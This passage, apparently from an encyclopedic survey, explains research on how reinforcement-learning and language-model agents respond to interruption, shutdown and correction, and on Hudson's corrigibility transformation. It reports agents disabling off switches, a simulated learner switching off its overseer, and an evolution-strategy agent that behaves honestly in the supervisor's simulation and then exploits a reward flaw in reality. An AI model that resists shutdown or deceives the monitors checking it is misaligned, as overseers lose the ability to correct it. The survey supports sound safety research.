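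Hudson's point about the agent itself is harder to answer. Orseau and Armstrong state that the override is part of the agent, not the environment, which keeps it out of the agent's reach by assumption. Arbital notes that their agents do not reason about themselves or modify their own code. Such a Q-learner has nothing to gain by disabling its override, because its Q-values are already calculated as if it will act freely. An agent that planned with an accurate model of its own workings would foresee the override and might see a benefit in removing it.

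### Policy search and scheduled interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning algorithm, and *policy search* in particular, could easily be made safely interruptible. Policy search adjusts the agent's behaviour directly according to the total reward it earns. Leike and colleagues list one common form, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible without modification. Langlois and Everitt showed that searching for the policy with the highest total reward produces agents that respond to interruptions.

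Interruptions that the agent knows about in advance raise a different problem. Suppose the operators stop the warehouse robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They want it to prepare for the stop, for instance by putting down a heavy box at 1:59, but not to resist it. A robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

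## How the learning algorithm decides the response to a restriction

A supervisor's override, a safety filter or a damaged motor can each stop a robot from carrying out the action its policy chose. Langlois and Everitt put all these cases into one model and used it to work out which learning algorithms produce agents that ignore such changes to their actions and which produce agents that try to escape them.

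### The modified-action model

The *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual model of states, actions and rewards. It gives the probability that the machine carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this probability equals π(a | s).

The model therefore contains two policies. The *virtual policy*, π, is the one the agent has learned, and the *empirical policy* is the one the machine executes. If the designers permit only the actions in a set C(s), the empirical policy is

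P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s, π) if a is in C(s), and 0 otherwise

where Z(s, π) is the total probability that the virtual policy gives to the permitted actions. This is the same rescaling as in action masking. For the earlier agent that ignores half of all shutdown requests, the virtual policy is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the empirical policy under the mask is 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. For example, a supervisor could simulate the agent in other states before letting it act, or inspect its neural network's activity and let it act only if satisfied.

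An agent that loses reward to a restriction can recover some of it in two ways. It can steer towards states where the restriction is weaker, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also shape its policy so that the restriction doesn't take effect. A network might come to look interpretable to an overseer when it isn't. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for the first an *adversarial state incentive* and the motive for the second an *adversarial policy incentive*. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the neural network that filtered its actions.

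### Four objectives

Different learning algorithms optimize different mathematical objectives. These all lead to the same best policy as long as the agent takes the actions its policy selects, but they can lead to different policies once something modifies those actions.

*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and moving towards those that received the most reward. They compare policies only by this total, so a policy ranks lower if it runs into a restriction that reduces its reward. Agents trained this way have both incentives.

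The other three objectives use action-values, which satisfy an equation of the form

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

and they differ in the choice of the next action, a′.

| Objective | Algorithm | Next action a′ | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Not used | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best of all actions | No | No |
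| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Drawn from the virtual policy | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Drawn from the empirical policy | Yes | No |

For Q-learning, the equation does not contain P_A, so the solution is the best policy for a world without the restriction. Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same update as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, has the same solution.

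Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary Sarsa algorithm. Its value estimates include the effect of restrictions on every later step, so the agent learns to avoid states where restrictions reduce its reward. But in its present state, it compares actions as if the machine will carry out whichever one it picks, so it has no incentive to disguise its policy.

This mixture can leave Empirical Sarsa without a stable policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions, where the machine replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. As long as the agent might choose another action, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the agent should always choose it. Once it always does, the replacement begins and the value of action 3 drops to −0.8.

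When a solution exists, all three value-based algorithms converge to it, provided the machine carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong needed the same condition.

To predict how an agent will respond to a restriction, a designer has to check whether the restriction affects the quantity that the learning algorithm optimises. Knowing whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is not enough. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to this distinction, since Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. It is on-policy, because it learns the value of the agent's current policy, yet it ignores restrictions just as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies are also on-policy, and they respond to restrictions in more ways than Empirical Sarsa does.

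### A supervisor that simulates the agent

To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In either case, it can complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort.

| Place | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
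| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, for ten million steps per run. All 100 runs of a given algorithm produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the reward table and the 10% chance of a switch.

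| Algorithm | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa began with honest behaviour in reality because of how they broke ties, then switched to behaviour that earned less.

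Q-learning estimates the value of choosing reality as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, the average it would earn if nobody intervened. It can discover the reward of 3 because it takes random actions on 10% of its steps, and the supervisor's simulation includes these random actions. With three actions to choose from, the simulated agent does something other than exploit about once in 15 times, and the real agent is then allowed to act freely.

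Empirical Sarsa learns that going to reality usually ends in an abort, so it chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes. It doesn't learn that exploiting in the simulation causes the aborts in reality. In the simulation, exploiting earns 1 and completing the task earns 0, so it keeps exploiting.

The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data, but it found the policy with the highest reward. That policy completes the task in the simulation, passes the supervisor's check, and then exploits the flaw when it acts in reality. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent holds back in some situations so that its supervisor lets it proceed where the stakes are higher.

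They suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best of the four, even though they earn the least, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward function obvious. An overseer who sees the agent abort about nine times out of ten will look for the cause, but would have little reason to after seeing an average reward of 2.7. A designer who chose the algorithm with the highest average reward would pick the one that deceives the supervisor.

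The advantage lasts only while the supervisor keeps checking. As soon as the checks stopped, the Q-learning agent would exploit the flaw on every visit to reality and earn the 2.8 it had expected all along. Someone has to notice the aborts and correct the reward function before then.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two gridworlds that Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017. In both, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step.

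In the *off-switch* gridworld, a robot walks through a warehouse to its goal. One tile in a narrow corridor has a 50% chance of stopping it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps at most. A button away from the direct route disables the interruption, but the robot's designers want it to leave the button alone. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing stops the robot, while the route through the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted robot loses 1 at every step and ends with −100. The direct route therefore earns −29 on average, so the robot gains an average of 67 by pressing the button.

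In the *whisky and gold* gridworld, a flask of whisky lies on the way to the gold. Drinking the whisky earns a reward of 5 but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

Both the interruption and the whisky replace the agent's chosen actions with others. The agent should ignore this in the warehouse but take it into account near the whisky.

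Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid for their tests to make learning easier. They also biased the drunken moves away from the gold, because random moves do less harm on a small grid. They recorded what each trained agent was most likely to do at its first chance to head for the button or the flask.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
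| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both cases. The Virtual Sarsa results on the off switch are the least certain, since individual runs switched back and forth between strategies, probably because of a fixed learning rate.

Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink the whisky because these algorithms value the next state as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. By that estimate, the whisky adds 5 points and has no drawback. The indifference that makes an agent easy to interrupt therefore also stops it from protecting its ability to act. Damage to a machine is the same kind of problem, so a robot trained this way would presumably keep planning routes that its worn motor can no longer follow.

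### Restriction or part of the world?

A designer can get the right behaviour in both gridworlds by choosing which action to record for training. If Q-learning records the action the agent carried out, the override does not affect the values it learns. If it records the action the agent proposed, it treats the override as part of the environment. An agent that has drunk the whisky then learns that trying to move right often takes it somewhere else, so it comes to avoid the whisky.

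Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep-learning relative of Q-learning, on the off-switch gridworld, and it ignored the interruptions as the theory predicts. But this result required a small change to the software, so that when an interruption turned the agent's "left" into "up", the training record contained "up".

Whether Rainbow drank the whisky also depended on how many steps of experience it learned from at a time. Rainbow normally learns from several, and with three it would quickly learn to avoid the flask. When the researchers set the number to one, it drank the whisky. The number probably matters because a longer stretch of experience contains some of the random moves that follow the drink. A programmer who adjusted it only to speed up learning could therefore change how the agent responds to an off switch.

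Choosing the record case by case has limits. According to Langlois and Everitt, a designer can treat an override as part of the world only if it depends solely on the state and what the policy does in that state. The supervisor in the simulation experiment bases its decision on what the policy does in other states, so its override doesn't qualify. The designer also has to anticipate each kind of override, because whether the agent ignores or responds to an unanticipated one depends on what the software happens to record.

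### What policy gradients do

Developers train most of today's systems, including language models, with policy gradients, which make an action more likely if good rewards followed it. Langlois and Everitt's four objectives don't include this method, but they tested a simple version of it, REINFORCE, on a machine with three levers that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The machine inverted the agent's preferences, so the less likely the policy was to choose a lever, the more often the machine pulled it.

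Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best lever and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst lever and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the two better levers and earned −0.54, the lowest score. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

Evidence from less contrived settings suggests that policy-gradient agents respond to restrictions. In the off-switch gridworld, Leike and colleagues also trained an agent with A2C, an actor-critic form of policy gradient, and it learned to press the button. Hudson's shutdown task is based on this gridworld, and its accept-only agents, also actor-critic networks, often pressed their button.

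Treating a restriction as part of the world rather than part of the agent may not change what the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that use action projection, which a designer can treat as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. It proves that for algorithms like A2C, both treatments lead to identical updates throughout training. Either way, the algorithm estimates the value of a state from the rewards the machine collected, which reflect any reward lost to overrides. The two treatments can lead to different results for algorithms whose policy always picks the same action in a given state. The analysis leaves out PPO, which modifies the basic policy gradient further.

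Dropping the overridden steps from training probably doesn't remove the incentive either. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that a step on which an override fully replaces the agent's action contributes nothing to the policy gradient, so the agent learns nothing about how to act there. But it still learns from the steps that led to the override, and low rewards followed those steps. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) excludes interrupted steps when adjusting a drone's policy but keeps them when estimating the value of the drone's situation. By this reasoning, the resulting agent should resemble Empirical Sarsa, which avoids places where overrides reduce its reward but doesn't disguise its policy. Nobody appears to have proved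 this for policy gradients in general.

Better optimisation is unlikely to make agents more indifferent. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the modified-action model as a causal diagram, notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about the override.

### Tests from 2026

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) had a supervisor stop a simulated moon lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. One existing training method gives the agent −1 for each stop and no other reward. The lander trained this way avoided stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. When the researchers also penalised departures from an earlier policy that reflected some knowledge of the task, the lander learned to land. Because the first lander was rewarded only for avoiding stops, the result doesn't show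 how strong the incentive to avoid them is in an agent with other goals.

The agent's response also depends on what the supervisor does during an override. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulated a learner, the "child", that can switch off its overseer, the "mother". In all five runs of every version, the child often switched the mother off if she only stopped it. The probability that it switched her off rounded to zero if she corrected it instead. This fits the earlier point that an agent has less reason to avoid a correction that leaves it something to gain. The result held at one setting of the rewards, and the simulation's care function doesn't itself protect the overseer.

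*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of both 2017 gridworlds, without explaining the goal or the rewards. On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 out of a maximum of 42 on the hidden measure of safe performance. But in its written reasoning, it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when it could no longer move, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

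Çağatan and Zhao describe the whisky task as nearly solved, with average rewards between 43.81 and 47.87. But walking around the flask earns only 44, so the best model, GPT-5-mini, must have collected the whisky's bonus in many episodes and still reached the gold quickly. This suggests that the whisky did little to impair the model's control in this version. If so, the score is little evidence of whether the model would protect its ability to act. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with a policy-gradient method, but on four other gridworlds.

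In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) let models learn from experience without changing their networks. After every three episodes, the model reviewed the results and rewrote its own instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only its rewards, it took the longer route past the button and walked around the whisky, as Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy both did. With fixed instructions and no review, it pressed the button and drank the whisky. Gemini 3 Flash also learned to avoid the whisky, but its off-switch results varied too much between runs to show a pattern.

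In another version, Gallego added a one-bit warning each time Claude stepped on the button or drank the whisky, and Claude then avoided both. The person who chose these triggers had already decided which override Claude should leave in place and which it should avoid.

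## Performance after an interruption ends

A robot may let an operator steer it aside without resisting and still drive badly after it regains control. Incentive theories don't cover this problem because they deal only with whether the agent gains by preventing the interruption. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible also leaves it out, since it assumes an agent that sees the whole state and so needs no memory. An agent that sees only part of the state has to remember what it can no longer see, and during an override it forms those memories while someone else chooses its actions.

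### Overriding a drone

Conrad and colleagues simulated a drone crossing a 20-metre square among ten other moving aircraft. The drone could track at most three at a time, from reports that were noisy, late and sometimes missing. It could see where its destination was for only 5 steps in every 45. Its memory was a set of numbers that a neural network updated at each step and used to choose the next turn. A drone without memory reached its destination in about 10% of flights, even with just three other aircraft.

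A supervisor sometimes takes over the steering for 10 or 20 steps, which is one or two seconds. The researchers programmed five supervisors:

- a rule-based controller that sees only what the drone sees
- a planner that knows where every aircraft really is
- a cautious supervisor that turns away from the nearest aircraft and ignores the destination
- a hostile supervisor that steers towards traffic
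- a supervisor that flies straight ahead, as a drone might after losing its radio link

The drones trained with the first four and met the fifth only in tests.

To isolate the effect of an override, the researchers flew each mission twice from the same start with the same random seed, once with the override and once without. They counted a mission as lost to interruption if only the uninterrupted flight succeeded. They left out pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of handback, to avoid blaming the drone for the supervisor's steering. The measure doesn't subtract missions that succeeded only with the override, so it can overstate the net harm.

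Overrides of 20 steps caused 30% of missions to fail when the hostile supervisor made them, and 23% when the rule-based controller did. The planner that knew every position did the least damage, but even its overrides caused some missions to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

One long override did more harm than several short ones. The drone lost about 30% of missions with four overrides of 5 steps, 37% with two of 10 steps, and 48% with one of 20 steps. With three overrides of 10 steps, it lost only 35%, although the overrides lasted 30 steps in total rather than 20. Conrad and colleagues suggest that flying freely between overrides lets the drone partly repair its memory.

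### What the override does to memory

The researchers used *probes* to measure what the memory contained. A probe is a simple linear formula that estimates a quantity, such as the drone's position, from the numbers in memory. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. In uninterrupted flights, the probes scored at least 0.80 for the drone's current position and 0.72 for its distance from the nearest aircraft.

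After an override, the probe's scores fell, most for facts about the past and for the drone's own next action. Scores for facts about the present fell less, probably because new observations soon replaced those facts. A lower score doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the memory may hold it in a form the probe can't read.

The researchers then sorted the flights into four groups by how far the scores had fallen. The share of missions lost to interruption rose from 39% in the group with the least degradation to 54% in the group with the most. This association remained after they controlled for how far the override had displaced the drone, its heading error and its distance from other aircraft. The trend is more informative than the rates themselves, because loss rates vary a good deal between the experiments and Conrad and colleagues don't reconcile them.

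To test whether memory itself does harm, the researchers copied the interrupted drone's memory into its uninterrupted twin at the moment control was handed back. The twin kept its own position and current observation. The collision rate rose by 4.6%, which probably means percentage points because the rate is a share of flight pairs. In a separate comparison, ordinary overrides led to later collisions in 15% of pairs, so the drone's altered position probably accounts for much of the harm.

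The damage lasts because the drone's memory and its flight path affect each other. When the researchers fed identical observations to an interrupted drone and its twin, the difference between their memories shrank steadily. In real flights it shrank much more slowly, because a drone with altered memory turns differently and so sees and stores different things.

Wiping the drone's memory when it regained control made collisions more common, because this also erased information the drone still needed. Freezing or hiding its observations during the override didn't reliably help either.

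Giving the drone information about the override did help. At each step, the redesigned drones also receive the last action they proposed and a flag that shows whether a supervisor replaced it. Conrad and colleagues built three versions. One feeds this information into the same memory as the observations, one gives it a separate memory, and one uses it to strengthen or weaken the observations before they enter memory. The original drone had trained with the same interruptions, so that training alone had not been enough.

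| Test | Original drone | Redesigned drones |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Missions lost, scheduled overrides | 23% | 7–14% |
| Missions lost, supervisor likelier to step in as traffic gets closer | 47% | 24–38% |
| Missions lost, human operator | 65% | 21–25% |

With scheduled overrides, the best design cut collisions after handback by 74% and lost missions by 69%, and it flew no worse than the original when nobody interrupted it. The separate memory was the weakest of the three designs and gave almost no benefit when the supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within 2 metres. The human test involved one operator and 40 flights per design, and all flights were in a simplified two-dimensional simulation.

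### Credit for interrupted steps

The drones learn with PPO, using an actor and a critic as Hudson's grid agents did. After each step, the algorithm calculates an *advantage*, which is how much better things turned out than the critic predicted, and adjusts the actor accordingly. During an override, the actor goes on proposing actions that nobody carries out. To avoid crediting those proposals with the results of the supervisor's steering, Conrad and colleagues use

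Ã_t = A_t if the drone's own action was carried out, and 0 otherwise

where A_t is the ordinary advantage at step t. The critic still learns from every step, including the interrupted ones.

By the earlier reasoning about policy gradients, a drone trained this way should still learn to avoid places where overrides reduce its reward. This is an inference that Conrad and colleagues didn't test. Suppose, for example, that a drone chooses equally often between two routes that differ only in their overrides. On the first, a pilot overrides the drone half the time, and each override lowers its reward by 10 points on average. The critic learns that this route is worth 5 points less than the other. Ignoring discounting, the advantage is −2.5 for choosing the first route and +2.5 for choosing the second. The drone makes this choice itself, before any override, so the rule doesn't set either advantage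 to zero. Training therefore makes the drone choose the route with fewer overrides more often.

The drones in the experiment had little opportunity to learn this. Each training override began at a random time between steps 20 and 200, regardless of the drone's position, so no route was more exposed to overrides than another. A drone could limit its losses only by arriving sooner or by flying in a way that made an override less harmful, such as keeping more space around itself.

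If pilots intervene in particular places, the drone would have a reason to avoid those places. That would be useful if pilots stepped in only to prevent collisions, but not if they wanted to inspect a drone that was behaving suspiciously. A drone loses 30 points for a collision, so if it can count on a supervisor to prevent collisions, it may instead learn to fly where the supervisor is watching.

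### Interrupting a language model's reasoning

A language model's memory of its task is mostly text, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) stopped models partway through this reasoning on maths and programming problems. In the main tests, they interrupted three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, at points from 10% to 90% of the way through. They either demanded an immediate answer, asked the model to hurry, or corrected the problem. For the corrections, they started the model on an altered problem and later supplied the changes needed to restore the original.

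Each kind of interruption caused a different failure. Models that had to answer at once often kept reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments, and their answers grew up to ten times longer. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". When asked to hurry, some models stopped thinking almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call "panic". On hard problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

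Corrections reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. About 80% of the errors after corrections at the 30% point involved "self-doubt", in which the model questioned the correction and went on solving the old problem, despite instructions to expect updates.

Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, solved the problem on the easier maths tests and helped on the harder ones. But adding the sentence involves no actual verification, and anyone able to insert text into the reasoning could attach it to a false correction, so it doesn't help a model tell its operators from impostors.

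A model's doubt about inserted text is useful when the text is wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran an experiment similar to the drone transplant. They changed a model's written reasoning partway through and let the same model continue. Most of the nine models nearly always recovered, often after writing "Wait" and checking the last step. Adding one correct step written by another model lengthened the reasoning by less than 14% for eight of the nine. Replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened it by between 53% and 665%.

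The most harmful change was paraphrasing everything the model had written so far. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, usually with shorter reasoning and more mistakes. Training a model to doubt less might therefore help it accept corrections but make it worse at noticing errors.

### Web agents and changes of mind

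In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six language models during 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a discussion forum and a map. The user added or withdrew a requirement or corrected a mistake, usually 60% of the way through. Whatever the agent had already done on the site stayed in place.

In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the map's search box, so it reported times for the wrong journey. As with the drone, something left over from before handback harmed performance afterward.

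Some interruptions led to shorter runs. When the user withdrew a requirement, every model took fewer actions on average than in matched runs without the interruption. The average reduction ranged from 1.7 to 8.1 actions across models, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 12.1 actions instead of 20.2. When the user added a requirement and both runs succeeded, the interrupted run was also shorter on average for all six models.

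These savings don't show that interruption itself is harmless. The uninterrupted agents never received the new information, so they might have kept searching for something the user no longer needed. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of the new information with the harm of the disruption. Some of that harm is visible in the tests with added requirements. Across the six models, 105 uninterrupted runs succeeded without the extra information, but 20 of the matching interrupted runs failed, though some of those failures may be due to chance.

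The effect of timing is unclear. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 57% of the time when the update came at the 80% point and 47% when it came at the 20% point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with late updates. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse when updates come late. However, their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error.

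*EchoChain* (2026) compared interrupted and uninterrupted conversations with four spoken-dialogue models. In a sample of 48 conversations, it found 92 failures with interruptions and 55 without. In one common failure, the model kept speaking as if the user had said nothing new.

### Resuming well and accepting interruption

An agent can accept every interruption and still be bad at resuming its task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five voice agents whose instructions required them to continue after an interruption. On average, they resumed 74% of the time after a simple pause, but only 49% of the time when the user had asked a question in between. The agents stopped when asked, and nothing suggests that they were resisting the user.

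Overall success rates can hide poor performance at resuming an interrupted task. In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots an urgent errand in the middle of a longer list. In one set of tests, the system with the higher overall success rate (51.7% against 49.6%) was worse at resuming the original list (49.0% against 56.1%).

Poor resumption can also look like refusal. A model may keep solving the old problem because it doubts the correction or because it is defending its goal, and the user is left in the same position either way. Better evidence of who sent the correction may help in the first case, but the second requires different incentives.

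The two properties also affect each other. Suppose the signal in the longer corridor pauses the robot for two steps instead of shutting it down. If the robot always resumes well, the direct walk is worth 17.48, more than the 14.08 it would get by disabling the signal first. If it fails to reach the target after more than 22% of pauses, disabling the signal becomes the better plan. So if a robot counts the reward it loses to interruptions, performing better after them weakens its incentive to avoid them. This doesn't help with permanent shutdown, because the robot never regains control.

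## Letting the agent refuse while rewarding it for accepting

Hudson's remedy, the *corrigibility transformation*, is meant to work for permanent shutdown too. It turns the robot's original goal into a new one, lets the robot refuse shutdown without penalty, and rewards it for not refusing.

### Building the new goal

In the longer corridor, the target is 10 steps away, a tile on the direct route shuts the robot down on 90% of walks, and disabling the signal first adds 6 steps. The transformation changes the robot's situation in four steps:

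1. Give the robot a way to refuse updates that costs it nothing. Walking straight and refusing is then worth 19.16 and pressing the button first is worth 14.08, so the robot has no reason to press the button.
2. Make the goal myopic, and set the reward for each action to its action-value under the original goal. The robot still walks towards a distant target, because the action-value takes the target into account.
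3. Calculate that action-value as if the robot were refusing updates, whether or not it is. Accepting and refusing now earn the same reward.
4. Add a bonus, δ (delta), to every action that accepts updates.

The new goal has a discount factor of 0 and the reward

R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × i

Here a is the base action and i is the accept-or-refuse bit, so a₁ accepts updates and a₀ refuses them. Q is the action-value under the original goal. Hudson set δ to 8 in the shutdown task. Treating each plan in the corridor as a single action gives these values:

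| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, accept | 1.92 | 27.16 |
| Button first, accept | 14.08 | 22.08 |
| Straight, refuse | 19.16 | 19.16 |
| Button first, refuse | 14.08 | 14.08 |

The transformed robot walks straight ahead and accepts the shutdown. It can do this while knowing that the signal will probably stop it and that its walks are worth only 1.92 on average by the original measure, because its new reward doesn't depend on either fact.

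In theory, any positive δ works. Both accepting plans receive the same bonus, so walking straight is worth 5.08 more than pressing the button whether δ is 0.01 or 1,000. The shutdown bonus worked only between 24.8 and 27.7. Unlike that bonus, the robot receives δ for every accepting action, whether or not a signal arrives, so it gains nothing by waiting for a signal.

If the goal were not myopic, the bonus would give the robot a new reason to stay switched on. With γ still at 0.95, a bonus of 8 on every step would be worth up to 8/(1 − 0.95) = 160 to a robot that never shut down.

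Hudson also has to calculate the action-values, Q, as if the robot will follow the best policy for its original goal from the next step on, including any refusals of updates. If Q accounted for refusal only on the present step, the robot on its first tile would expect to accept the shutdown five steps later. A step forward would then be worth 1.92 and a step back towards the button 14.08, so the robot would go to the button.

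Sometimes an agent would want an update even under its original goal, for instance if the update also made the agent faster. Hudson suggests using the higher of the two action-values in such cases, though the proofs cover the simpler formula.

### A formal definition

Under Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where updates sent through designated channels failed to change its goal, in any or all of the states where they might arrive. In symbols,

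A*(s; P) = A*(s; P_C) for every state s and every set of states C

where P gives the probability of each next state, and A*(s; P) is the set of actions that some optimal policy might take in s. P_C is the same as P except in the states in C, where the agent keeps its goal when a designated update arrives:

P_C(s′, G | s, a) = P(s′, G | s, a) + Σ P(s′, G′ | s, a)

G is the agent's present goal, s′ is the next state of everything else, and the sum runs over the other goals G′ that a designated update could give the agent.

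A corridor robot that can only accept updates fails this test because it presses the button, but would walk straight ahead if the signal had no effect on it. A robot that has the original goal and can refuse without penalty also fails. Refusing is its only best choice when the signal works, but accepting would be just as good if the signal did nothing. A robot that waits on the signal tile for a shutdown bonus of 128 fails too, since it would stop waiting if the signal could no longer shut it down.

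The transformed goal passes for the following reasons:

1. The reward for an action depends only on Q(s, a₀) and on whether the action accepts updates.
2. Designated updates have no effect on an agent that refuses them, so Q(s, a₀) is the same under P and P_C.
3. Every action therefore earns the same reward in both worlds, and the same actions are best.

The definition doesn't cover channels other than the designated one. In the shutdown task, the transformed agents learned to disable the undesignated tile, as Hudson intended. But designers may also keep an emergency switch as a backup in case a robot starts refusing. If the robot can't refuse that switch without penalty, its action-values give it the same incentive to disable the switch.

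### No loss until an update is requested

Hudson's main theorem is that, until someone sends an update through a designated channel, an agent with the transformed goal earns as much reward, by the original measure, as an agent that pursues the original goal directly. In the corridor, both robots take the same five steps to the signal tile. If no signal comes, both carry on to the target.

The transformed robot can do better than one that keeps its original goal and has to accept updates, because it doesn't take a six-step detour when nobody was going to stop it.

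Hudson also shows that no corrigible goal does better than the transformed one. Hudson compares goals in a world where designated updates never change them, which is fair to corrigible agents because they act the same way there. The comparison leaves out whatever the original goal loses when real updates take effect. Hudson extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of the state, as long as they can observe their own goal.

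These results rest on what Hudson calls Condition 1, which requires an action to have the same effect on the outside world whichever goal the agent has. This holds for a robot alone in a corridor, but can fail when people know what the robot wants. Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent, in which case the theorem understates the agent's performance. But people could also cooperate less readily. For example, a customer with an urgent parcel might prefer a courier that nobody can halt on the way.

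The original goal must also be *basic*, meaning that its reward depends on the world and the agent's actions, but not on what goal the agent has. Reaching a target is a basic goal, but it stops being basic if the robot must also still want to reach the target, because an update to the robot's goal would then directly reduce the reward. If the goal isn't basic, the transformation still removes the agent's instrumental reasons for avoiding updates, but it can't make the goal corrigible.

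A designer can easily write down a basic goal, but it is harder to be sure that the agent has learned one. If the agent's goal never changed during training, nothing in its experience showed it how to value a future in which it has a different goal. Two agents could behave identically in training even if only one of them treats an update to its goal as bad in itself.

### Avoidance that costs nothing

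The transformation discourages avoidance only because avoidance loses the robot some reward. If the corridor's button were on the direct route and took no time to press, pressing it and accepting updates would be worth 27.16, the same as leaving it alone, so the robot would have no reason to prefer either. Its goal would still count as corrigible, because the same two plans would tie for best if the signal did nothing.

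Hudson advises setting up the designated channels so that disrupting them lowers the agent's reward. This may not be enough when the agent avoids a channel as a side effect of doing something useful. Suppose a side passage bypasses the signal tile and is one step shorter than the direct route. Taking it and accepting updates is worth 20.17 + 8 = 28.17, so the robot takes it on every walk. The signal then never reaches the robot, even though it isn't trying to escape correction. Overseers could avoid this with a channel that works wherever the robot goes, such as a radio signal.

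### Updates in the middle of an action

An update may arrive while the agent is partway through an action. Even a myopic robot can have a reason to prevent this. If it earns its reward when a box lands on a shelf, it loses that reward if a shutdown stops its arm halfway.

Hudson calls a goal *interruptible* if the agent's best actions don't depend on what an update does to the action it interrupts. (Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility is about what an agent learns from overrides.) The transformed goal is interruptible because its reward doesn't depend on how the action turns out. The training software can give the robot its reward after it has chosen an action and before it moves, so interrupting the action doesn't change that reward.

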